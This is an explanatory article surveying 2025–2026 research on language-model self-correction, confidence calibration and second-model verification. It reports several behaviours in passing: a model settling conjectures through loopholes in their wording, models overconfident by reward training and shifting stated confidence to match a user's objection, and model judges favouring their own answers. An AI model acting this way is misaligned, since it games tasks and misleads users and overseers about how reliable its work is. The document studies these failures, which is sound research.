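Since reviews help on some questions and hurt on others, Zhang also trained small programs to predict from the first answer whether a review was worth running. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, reviewing every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while reviewing only the selected answers raised it to 86.0%. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, reviewing every answer raised accuracy by nearly 28 points, and reviewing only the selected answers lost that entire gain. These results are tentative because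 Zhang could not confirm in every case that the programs were tested on questions absent from their training data.

### Missing one's own mistakes

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge to recognize it or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these causes by presenting the same error in two places. In one version, the user writes that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the same words are placed at the start of the model's reply, and the model continues from there. If a model corrects the error only when the user makes it, the model has enough knowledge to correct it in both cases.

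Tsui defines a model's *blind spot* as 1 minus the rate at which it reaches the right answer after its "own" error divided by the rate at which it does so after the user's. A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 20% of its own has a blind spot of 1 − 20/80, or 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 downloadable models that had not been trained to reason at length, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic.

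Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The blind spot probably comes from the examples developers use to train models to hold conversations. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", in several collections of these examples. The typical example contained none of these words in the ordinary collections, but 170 in one collection written by reasoning models. Training a model on just 5,306 examples of errors followed by corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

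This suggests pasting the model's answer into a new conversation as somebody else's work. That helps less than the 64.5% figure implies, because Tsui planted most of the errors. When errors that models had actually made and left uncorrected were presented as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Models also recover more easily from planted errors than from natural ones in their chains of thought. Greater readiness to reject other people's work can also lower accuracy. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026), Qwen3-8B got 788 of 1,000 mathematics questions right after reviewing its own answers, but 743 after reviewing another model's.

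### Reviewing again and again

In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested whether several reviews help more than one. They used eight downloadable models with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters. Each model wrote its reasoning one step at a time and then judged whether the answer was right. If it judged the answer wrong, it looked for the first faulty step and started again from the step before.

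The models were good at correcting mistakes when the researchers used the known answers to tell them which solutions were wrong, and accuracy rose by 20% to 40%. When the models had to judge for themselves, they flagged 68.3% of wrong answers but also 33.1% of right ones. They changed 10.9% of the initially right answers to wrong ones and corrected 6.2% of the initially wrong ones. At those rates, the formula shows that revision lowers accuracy for any model that starts above about 36%.

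As the rounds went on, the models flagged more of the wrong answers but recognized fewer of the right ones. Selection probably explains part of this decline, because a right answer leaves the loop as soon as the model recognizes it, and the ones left for later rounds are harder to recognize. Asking for nine judgments instead of one didn't solve the problem. When the model revised an answer only if it had judged it wrong all nine times, it made 6.0% of right answers wrong and fixed 3.5% of wrong ones.

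The way the loop ended was more informative. When the model accepted its answer, it had made 2.5% of right answers wrong and corrected 6.4% of wrong ones. The share of right answers made wrong was 51.3% when the model reported an error it could not find, and 77.4% when it ran out of attempts. Samanta and colleagues therefore had the system return to its first answer in the last two cases, and self-correction then produced a net gain in nearly every round.

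### How good the judging has to be

A poor verifier can still be useful if the solver gets to try again. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, proved when this holds in an idealized model of reasoning. The solver proposes a step, which is right with probability *μ*, then checks it and tries again until a step passes. Let *a* be the chance of accepting a wrong step and *r* the chance of rejecting a right one. Checking and retrying does at least as well as not checking if and only if *a* + *r* is at most 1.

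On each try, the solver proposes and accepts a right step with probability *μ*(1 − *r*), and a wrong one with probability (1 − *μ*)*a*. The share of accepted steps that are right is the first probability divided by the sum of the two. This share is larger than *μ* exactly when right steps pass more often than wrong ones, that is, when 1 − *r* > *a*. If the verifier accepts steps by tossing a coin, *a* + *r* = 1 and the share stays at *μ*.

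Suppose each step is right 90% of the time, and the solver rejects 40% of right steps and accepts 30% of wrong ones. Even with checking this poor, an accepted step is right with probability 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.03), or about 94.7%. Over ten steps, the chance of a fully correct solution rises from 35% to 58%.

The models that Samanta and colleagues tested met this condition on average. They accepted 31.7% of wrong answers and rejected 33.1% of right ones, a total well under 100%, but their revisions did more harm than good. The theorem assumes unlimited attempts and constant error rates, whereas these models had limited attempts and became worse at recognizing right answers with each round. A misunderstanding that makes a model give a wrong answer may also make it accept that answer and reject the right one, so *a* + *r* can be below 1 on average but above 1 on the questions where the model needs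 help.

Yu and colleagues also trained tiny models, with between 1 million and 16 million parameters, to multiply and to solve Sudoku puzzles. Reflection improved accuracy as long as the models didn't reject too many correct steps. Further training that rewarded correct final answers could make the models reflect more often, but it did little to reduce their errors of judgment.

### Training a model to judge its own answers

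Developers can also directly train a model to judge its own answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with three small Qwen2.5 models in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. The model solves mathematics problems, and a program marks the solutions against the known answers. The researchers then select equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so that the model can't score well by always giving the same verdict. The model reads each problem with its own solution and says whether the solution is right. It is rewarded only when its verdict matches the program's mark, not for solving problems.

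They compared this with the usual training, which rewards only right solutions. The percentage of correct verdicts on solutions by another model was:

| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that training a model to solve problems doesn't teach it to judge answers. Their results clearly support this for the two smaller models. For the largest, training to solve improved the verdicts almost as much as training to judge, so the conclusion may not hold for bigger models. Even the best model gave the wrong verdict about 30% of the time.

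More surprisingly, training models only to judge answers also improved their ability to solve problems. On six sets of mathematics problems, the models trained only to judge averaged 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4%, from smallest to largest, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for those trained only to solve. The 7B model trained to judge also needed only about a quarter as much text as the one trained to solve. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the 7B model its best average, 40.3%.

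A model can also learn to check its work from a stronger model. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. A small model attempted a task, then a stronger model took over to test and repair the result. The researchers trained the small model on the stronger one's part of the successful attempts. This raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate on a set of 89 tasks from 46.4% to 63.3%. Training the same model to imitate the stronger model's complete solutions raised the rate only to 55.1%, perhaps because this gave it little practice with its own mistakes.

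### Checks that bring in something new

The survey *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that the value of a revision depends on what information is available in the second pass that wasn't in the first. Intrinsic self-correction adds very little. Running a program, or comparing a result with an independently known value, adds information that doesn't come from the model's assessment of its own work.

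*BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) checks solutions to competition mathematics problems in two directions. The backward check puts the answer into the original problem to see whether it meets the conditions. The forward check goes through the solution's main claims in order. In both, the model can use ordinary mathematical software for exact calculations. If the problem is to find every number whose square is 9 and the solver answers 3, the backward check passes because 3² is 9, but the forward check should reveal that the solution never considered −3. A forward check of a long solution, though, may miss a condition that the backward check tests directly. The system accepts an answer only if the same version passes both checks, so a revised answer must pass both again.

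The researchers tested the method on 170 hard problems with small or inexpensive models, including GPT-5.4-Mini and versions of DeepSeek and Gemini. On average, it was 13.5 percentage points more accurate than the best existing method they tried, and it also did better than either direction alone.

Agents can run their own tests, but a model that designs a test may leave out the case that would reveal an error. Luo and colleagues studied this in ten agents. They found the point at which each agent first had a complete solution, recreated that state on a fresh machine and graded it with the official tests. The agents checked their work 99.5% of the time. When a check reported an error, the error was real 92.7% of the time. But the checks caught only 61.4% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired only about half of those.

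An agent's passed check was weak evidence that its solution was right, because most first solutions were wrong. Only 51.5% of the solutions that passed were right. If 31 of 100 solutions are right, and 90% of those pass along with 39% of the other 69, then about 28 right solutions and 27 wrong ones pass. A failed check deserves much more trust. Although passes were unreliable, the extra work after the first complete solution raised the success rate by 25.4 points on average, and by at least 14.6 points for every agent.

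In *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics*, Padhi (2026) describes how to make such checks stronger and reports two months of work with Claude on problems posed by the mathematician Doron Zeilberger and his collaborators.

Padhi, whose mathematical training was one university calculus course, chose the problems, ran the computations and demanded checks. Claude supplied the ideas, the proofs and the code. Together they solved five of the problems.

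Padhi's first rule was to try every new tool on a problem with a known answer, the same precaution that led Thomas Nicely to the Pentium fault. These trials exposed a routine in a mathematical software library that failed on the library's own documented examples, and a wrong sign that had corrupted two days of results. Without them, Padhi might have blamed the mathematics. In another case, Claude had built a chain of five steps and checked each against the one before. A twenty-line script then compared the whole chain's output with seven values known from elsewhere, and all seven agreed.

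As another safeguard, Padhi took a formula for counting arrangements, removed the part that dealt with positions, and tested the reduced version, which was expected to fail. It gave wrong counts in exactly the cases where the missing part should have mattered. If the counts had still been right, the full formula's success would have been no evidence that the part worked.

Padhi and Claude also derived results twice, using different methods. One problem concerned Chomp, a game in which players take turns biting pieces from a rectangular chocolate bar and whoever eats the poisoned corner loses. The goal was to find a bar with at least three winning first moves. They calculated that the 10 × 42 bar has exactly three, then confirmed this with a second calculation that arranged the positions differently and with a separately written program.

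According to Padhi, comparison with an independently known quantity caught every error on the paper's list, and inspection caught none. This strongly supports outside checks, but it is weaker evidence against inspection, because a specialist might have spotted mistakes that someone with one calculus course could not. The list also omits any errors that nobody found.

A pattern that fits the known values may still fail on the next one. In the work on Chomp, one sequence began 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, but the next term was 12. Claude reported such patterns with as much confidence as results it had verified exactly.

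## What a model's stated confidence is worth

A confident tone, like Claude's in the work on Chomp, is hard to measure, but confidence stated as a number can be tested. If a model says it is 90% sure of each of a hundred answers, anyone who knows the right answers can check whether about 90 are correct.

There are three ways to get such a number. One is to read the probability the model assigns to its words. On a multiple-choice question, this is the probability of the letter it picks. A longer answer can be worded in many ways, so *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the confidence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. These probabilities can mislead when the model writes out its reasoning before answering.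 *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that has just written that the answer should be C will give C a high probability, however poor the reasoning was.

Another way is to ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected sets of 50 answers to graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the sets, and in 48% of those sets that answer was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was about as accurate, but its answers agreed less often. Agreement is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right, though repeated answers can still be useful for taking a vote.

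The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask it how sure it is. A typical prompt, from *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), contains the question, the model's answer and a request for a score from 0 to 100. This works with any model, including those whose makers keep the word probabilities private. Ding compared all three signals on 50 of the science questions and found that none was clearly best, though a test that small could easily miss a difference.

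### Calibration and discrimination

A model has good *calibration* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. It has good *discrimination* if it gives higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones, and it can have either quality without the other.

Suppose it rains on two days out of ten. Ann forecasts an 80% chance of rain on each of the eight dry days and 90% on each of the two wet ones. Ben forecasts 20% every day.

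| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 82% | 20% |
| Days with rain | 20% | 20% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.514 | 0.16 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 1 | 0.5 |

The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. Ann's gap is 0.1 on the two wet days and 0.8 on the eight dry ones, so her score is (2 × 0.01 + 8 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.514. Someone who said 50% every day would have scored 0.25.

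AUROC measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen wet day had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen dry one, with ties counting as half. Ann gave every wet day a higher forecast than every dry day, so anyone who keeps a record of her forecasts can correct them by reading "90%" as rain and "80%" as dry. Relabeling can't improve Ben's forecasts, and they can't help anyone choose a day for a picnic, because he says the same thing every day.

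The Brier score rewards honest forecasts. If the true chance is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. The first term doesn't depend on the forecast and is small when the outcome is nearly certain, so a model that is almost always right can get a good score more easily than one facing harder questions. To measure calibration alone, researchers often use the *calibration error*. They group answers into bands of similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band. Ann's calibration error is 66 percentage points and Ben's is zero.

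### Forecasts on open conjectures

A 2026 test of a frontier model in mathematics gave a result much like Ann's. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a version of the flagship model OpenAI released that summer. They asked it for 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which applies calculus to the study of shapes. The model was to list only problems it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two sessions, and to state its chance for each. It then worked on them until September 1, nearly three weeks after making the list.

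The researchers excluded 13 problems. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, three made no clear claim, and the model solved two only through loopholes in their wording. Its forecasts for the other 87 averaged 62%, which would mean about 54 successes, but it solved nine. All nine have formal proofs in Lean, though some of the proofs assume geometric facts that Lean's library doesn't yet contain.

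| Stated chance | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time or the about 0.093 for saying 10% every time. But their AUROC was 0.714, so a solved problem had a higher forecast than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. That figure is based on only nine successes, not all independent, because one argument settled two of the problems and another settled three.

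The model often gave high forecasts to problems whose structure it could exploit, which explains why its ranking was useful. It also tended to treat a promising reduction as nearly a proof. For example, it reduced the problem it rated at 90% to a set of inequalities that it could not prove.

Letting the model choose the conjectures probably made it look more overconfident. Anyone who makes rough estimates and then keeps only the high ones will keep many overestimates. The model might look less overconfident on conjectures that somebody else picked.

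### The same model on other tasks

GPT-5.6 Sol was also overconfident about financial documents. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six models 41 questions about invented financial and insurance documents, running each question three times. When given only the documents needed for the answer, GPT-5.6 Sol always stated at least 90% confidence and averaged 98.5%, but it was right 82.9% of the time. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence matched its accuracy more closely. Its answers at 90% or above averaged 94.5% confidence, and 94.8% of them were right.

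Part of GPT-5.6 Sol's gap may come from the grading. The program that marked the answers rejected some correct ones because of their format, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". Each false rejection makes a model look more overconfident than it is. Accepting a few such variants changed 46 of nearly 1,500 verdicts across the six models from wrong to right. A fuller regrading, still provisional, had a larger effect. In tests where the folder also contained irrelevant papers, the share of wrong answers that models had stated with at least 80% confidence fell from 72% to about 50%.

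*Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which models judged whether each of 198 faces was a photograph or made by AI. The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 92.8%, and its average confidence was within 0.1 points of that. It was 8.5 points more confident when right than when wrong, and its Brier score was 0.073. The close match between average confidence and accuracy doesn't prove that the model was well calibrated at every confidence level, because too much confidence on some faces can cancel out too little on others.

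In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026), six models read three handwritten answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" and had to match them to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. With no other information about the source, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 63% of the time and 64% confident on average. This is another case where average confidence closely matched accuracy, but across four versions of the task, the model's confidence had no detectable correlation with whether it was right.

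| Task for GPT-5.6 Sol | Average confidence | Right or solved | Confidence on right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial documents | 98.5% | 82.9% | 90% or more on every answer |
| Portraits | 93% | 93% | 8.5 points higher when right |
| Ages of writers | 64% | 63% | No detectable link |
| Open conjectures (Sol Ultra) | 62% | 10% | Higher for the solved problem in 71% of pairs |

When a model stated a confidence of a little over 60%, it succeeded nearly two times in three on portraits but one time in ten on mathematics. A good record on portraits is therefore weak evidence that the same model's confidence can be trusted on mathematics.

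### Comparing one model with another

In Lee's test, a model's confidence depended more on which model it was than on whether the answer was right. With no information about the source, DeepSeek V4 averaged 88% confidence and was right 23% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 averaged 67% and was right 94% of the time. Anyone who settled a disagreement between them by taking the more confident answer would usually have chosen the wrong one. Only Fable 5's confidence correlated positively with correctness, and the correlation was weak, at 0.12. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and the older GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. The test shows that confidence can be this misleading, but it can't show how often, because it used only three texts and the one by a 17-year-old was unusually formal.

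ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models on a broader set of 200 multiple-choice questions. Some needed calculation or spatial reasoning, and some asked for a particular word in a well-known book. Others were practically unknowable, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. With four options, someone who guesses and honestly states 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, another recent model, scored 0.367. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

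The researchers stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. But its score matched Claude Opus 4.6's to three decimal places, so the top of the table is weak evidence that greater accuracy doesn't always bring better calibration. Stronger evidence comes from the five models that were at least reasonably accurate at some tasks but scored worse overall than honest guessing.

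Michael and colleagues studied how confidence changes with difficulty in 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, but they were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. People show the same pattern, which arises whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

The researchers asked models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age they had already reached. The models also estimated their chance of being within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the correct age. To measure the difficulty exactly, the researchers took the true chance from official US life tables. Average confidence was 34.2% for a one-year margin, compared with a true chance of 9.6%, and 80.5% for a 20-year margin, compared with a true chance of 92.0%.

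For the five models that reason at length before answering, stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true chance, compared with 0.48 for the other six. The reasoning models also tended to be larger and more capable, so this comparison can't show how much of the difference came from reasoning. Reasoning may well help, because it lets a model estimate the odds before it states a number. ffrench-Constant and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running GPT-5 at different reasoning settings. Its Brier score, where lower is better, improved from 0.141 at the low setting to 0.117 at the standard one, but the high setting brought no further improvement (0.121).

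### Why training can produce overconfidence

A language model first learns to predict text, and at that stage its probabilities are usually fairly well calibrated. Developers then train it to follow instructions and hold conversations. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open-weight models before and after this training. On average, the chat versions were about 5 points more accurate, but their calibration error was about 16 points higher.

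Xie and colleagues trace much of this to reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that earn a reward. Suppose for a certain kind of question answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. A model that learns by imitating correct examples will give A a probability of about 60%. If the model is instead rewarded only for being right, and it chooses A with probability *x*, its expected reward is 0.6*x* + 0.4(1 − *x*), or 0.4 + 0.2*x*, which is highest when *x* is 1. Training therefore pushes the model toward choosing A every time, although A is right only 60% of the time. This could also explain why GPT-4.1's answers agreed with one another so often when they were wrong.

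The argument applies directly to the probabilities of words and to repeated answers. It explains less about a confidence number that the model states after answering, because a reward for correctness alone doesn't depend on that number. Still, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that, in tests on small models, rewarding only correctness produced more overconfidence than the other schemes compared.

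Other pressures affect stated confidence more directly. Michael and colleagues suggest that people who rate a model's replies may prefer confident ones. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points to tests that give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer. On such a test, a guess with even a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the guess was more likely right than wrong.

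Chat models also express more confidence in an answer when it is presented as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed identical answers either in the model's reply or in the user's message, much as Tsui did with errors. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer was in the model's reply, depending on how the researchers asked for it. Presenting the answer as the user's improved calibration, but almost anything that lowered confidence would have done so in this test, because the models rated all four options for each question and three were always wrong.

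Asking for a number can itself make matters worse. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B, a small model, puzzles such as this: a pencil is in the red, white or blue box, and it isn't in the white one. Is it in the blue box? When the model answered in words, it wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of such cases, writing "is" instead of "might be", for example. When it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it chose 5 in 80% of them. (Some of those scores may be innocent, since a model could be certain that the clues don't settle the question.)

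The researchers found that the model expressed certainty by default and that a small group of internal features produced its expressions of doubt. Strengthening 20 of these features corrected 32 of 34 errors in the worded answers but only 1 of 241 in the numerical scores. At least in this model, the numerical scores were largely independent of the process that produced words of doubt such as "might".

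### What retraining achieves

Developers can reward a model for accurate confidence as well as for right answers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, start from the reward *z* − (*c* − *z*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. At 10% confidence, a wrong answer scores only −0.01. The subtracted term is the Brier penalty, so for any given answer the model gets the highest average reward by stating the true chance that the answer is right.

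Training can reward a model for stating low confidence only when the model does so, and the models in the study stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. The researchers therefore added an earlier stage, in which the model learns from examples with a wide range of confidence levels. To make these examples, they have the model attempt each question 50 times. The target confidence for each attempt is halfway between the overall success rate and that attempt's own score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 30 attempts succeed, the success rate is 60%, so the right answers get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%.

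They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on both mathematics and general questions:

| Training | Calibration error, mathematics | Calibration error, general questions |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 34 points | 47 points |
| Reward for honest confidence | 14 points | 31 points |
| Early stage, then the same reward | 9 points | 18 points |

The model's confidence also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.86 on mathematics and from 0.66 to 0.71 on general questions, and accuracy didn't fall. But the calibration error on general questions remained twice as large as on mathematics. Xie and colleagues report an even lower calibration error, 3.4 points instead of 16.3, after retraining Qwen3-4B, but their training data covered the same seven tasks as their tests. Retraining works on familiar tasks but brings only part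 of the benefit on other kinds of question.

### Using confidence in a dispute

Confidence is most useful for deciding what to check first. Khaitan and colleagues note that four of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of at least 75% were successes (24%), compared with five of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician with time to check only a few would have done well to start with those 17, even though the forecasts were much too high.

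Checking the answers in which a model states low confidence can find errors. When Sánchez added irrelevant papers to the folder, Fable 5 gave 118 answers with a usable confidence score, and the grader marked 23 of them wrong. A reviewer who checked only the 37 answers with stated confidence below 90% would have found 14 of the 23 errors. The other nine had stated confidence of 90% or more, so high confidence would not have been enough to show that a disputed answer was right. This method would have found very few of GPT-5.6 Sol's errors, because almost all of its answers were in the top confidence band.

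According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, models may adjust their confidence to agree with what the user believes. If someone objects to an answer and asks the model again how confident it is, a drop from 95% to 60% may reflect the objection's tone more than its merit.

A model's stated confidence can serve as a starting estimate, to weigh against the result of a check, if someone has measured how well its confidence matches its accuracy on the same kind of task. Without that record, even 98% means little. A percentage also gives people no reasoning steps to examine. A model could be 98% sure that 62 × 79 is 4858, and casting out nines would still prove it wrong.

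## Using a second model as the verifier

A second language model can judge answers when there is no equation to test or formal proof to check. The usual arrangement is *rejection sampling*, in which the solver answers, the verifier accepts or rejects the answer, and the solver tries again after each rejection. The user sees only the accepted answer.

Suppose the solver gives 1,000 answers and 600 are right. A verifier that passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones accepts 540 right answers and 120 wrong ones, so 82% of the accepted answers are right. If it passes 80% of wrong answers, it accepts 320 of them, and only 63% of the accepted answers are right. In general, let *A* be the share of the solver's answers that are right, *t* the share of right answers that the verifier passes, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it passes. Then, by the same reasoning as for a solver that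 checks its own steps:

accuracy of accepted answers = *At* / (*At* + (1 − *A*)*f*)

The *verifier gain* is this figure minus *A*. It is about 22 percentage points for the first verifier and 3 for the second.

The solver gives 1.5 right answers for every wrong one, and the verifier multiplies that ratio by *t*/*f*, which is 3 in the first case and 1.125 in the second. A stricter verifier with a *t*/*f* of 3, one that passes 45% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones, also gives 82%, but the solver then needs an average of three attempts to get an answer accepted instead of one and a half. How often a verifier's verdicts are correct is a poor guide to the gain. If a solver is right 90% of the time, a verifier that accepts everything is also correct 90% of the time, but its gain is zero.

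The formula applies when the verifier checks a set of answers once. Accuracy can be lower if the solver retries a problem until the verifier passes an answer. Suppose the solver always gets the same 60% of problems right and the other 40% wrong. New attempts at a hard problem then only produce more wrong answers, until the verifier passes one, so accuracy stays at 60% however many attempts the solver has. Real solvers fall between this case and the one the formula describes.

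### Models judging themselves and each other

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measured verifier gain for 37 downloadable models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Some had only been trained to predict text, and most of the results on judging come from the 21 that had further training. The nine benchmarks covered logical formulas, Sudoku, products of 4 × 4 matrices, two levels of school mathematics, everyday knowledge and three sets of academic questions. The verifier read the problem and the answer, wrote out its reasoning and ended with "correct" or "incorrect".

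The researchers first tested whether the calculated gain predicts how much retrying helps. They paired 12 solvers with 12 verifiers and gave each solver up to ten attempts per problem. Pairs with a higher calculated gain improved more, and the calculated gain matched the actual improvement more closely with ten attempts than with three.

Models gained least from judging their own answers, slightly more from judging those of their own family, and most from judging those of other families. Better solvers gave more correct verdicts overall, but they also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from themselves or their own family. They were slightly stricter with other families' wrong answers. Reasoning training had a similar effect on the Qwen models, reducing the gain from judging their own answers and raising the gain from judging other families' answers.

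One reason, Lu and colleagues suggest, is that the stronger models already check their work while solving, so a second check by the same model adds little. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. This evidence is weak, because "wait" doesn't always introduce a real check and the model families differ in many other ways. Strong solvers also have fewer mistakes left to catch, but that can't explain why they accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers. The misunderstanding that produced a wrong answer may also have misled them when they checked it, or their few remaining mistakes may be the hardest to spot.

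The researchers measured how similar two models were by turning each solution into a list of numbers that represents its content and comparing the lists. Verifiers passed more wrong answers when they were more similar to the solver. When the models came from different families, the gain fell clearly as similarity rose, but the gains within families were too small to show a strong pattern. This correlation doesn't prove that similarity is the cause, but it is what one would expect if similar models tend to make the same mistakes.

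Models with different brand names may still reason in similar ways. The DeepSeek models in this study were Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained further on its own model's output. A better way to choose a verifier is to compare its mistakes with those of the model it will check, using problems with known answers.

Verification helped most with logical formulas, Sudoku and school mathematics. It helped less with matrix products and with questions of fact, which take the same knowledge to check as to answer. Lu and colleagues say that matrix products offer no shortcut for checking. This overlooks Freivalds' test, but the test saves little on matrices this small, since one round takes about 48 multiplications, compared with 64 for the whole product.

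### Preference for one's own output

All these benchmarks have an answer key. When the task is to write something useful, there is no key, and the verifier usually has to choose the best of several answers. A model may favor its own answers because it is biased toward them or because they really are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses ways to tell these cases apart, such as using tasks whose answers researchers can verify.

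Another way is to have several judges rank the same answers, as *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) did with eight models on medical questions. Every judge favored its own answers, including judges whose answers were among the weakest. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models ranked that same answer, so the answer's quality can't account for the gap.

Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues compared 20 models and found that more capable ones were no less biased toward their own work, and sometimes more so.

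This bias doesn't always show up clearly. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how safely models respond to children, used a panel of frontier models as judges and found no strong tendency for them to fail their own family's responses less often. The judges decided whether a response was acceptable, which may leave less room for taste than ranking answers from best to worst. When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged alone, its verdicts were the least stable and agreed least with people's.

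### Judging the answer or each step

Developers can also train a model specifically to verify. The simplest method is to show it many solutions marked right or wrong by their final answers. This is cheap because a program can do the marking, but a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning is still marked right. A *process* verifier learns from marks on each step instead. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers compared the two approaches in 2022, and that Hunter Lightman and colleagues established the modern form of process verifier in 2023 with a collection of marked steps called PRM800K. Marking steps by hand is expensive, so later projects automated much of it.

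A verifier that reads from the top and stops at the first suspicious step may flag the wrong one. Suppose a garden has a perimeter of 20 meters and is 4 meters longer than it is wide. A solver writes that the length and width add up to 20, concludes that they are 12 and 8, and then adds the four sides and gets 40. The mistake is in the first step, where the length and width should add up to 10, but the contradiction with the given perimeter first appears in the last step, which adds the sides correctly.

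Wang and colleagues therefore ask two questions about each step: whether what came before supports it, and whether it is a sound basis for what comes next. If the answers conflict, the system splits that part of the solution into smaller steps and looks again. It then draws up a list of up to five suspects, rewrites each one and checks whether the repair removes the contradiction. They tested this on 400 solutions to grade-school problems, in which people had marked the first error. The table gives the percentage of faulty solutions in which each method found it:

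| Model used as verifier | Whole solution at once | Each step, forward only | Both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.7 | 71.0 | 76.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.6 | 68.6 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.7 | 79.7 | 80.7 |

Looking in both directions improved on the forward method by about 6 points for one model and by 2 points or less for the others. It helped more when errors had to pass through more steps. On sums arranged in triangles, Llama's score barely changed for the smallest triangles but rose from 46.6% to 56.5% for the largest. In medical reasoning with planted errors, the method found at most 42% of the errors, and the model that found the most also rejected more than half of the sound solutions.

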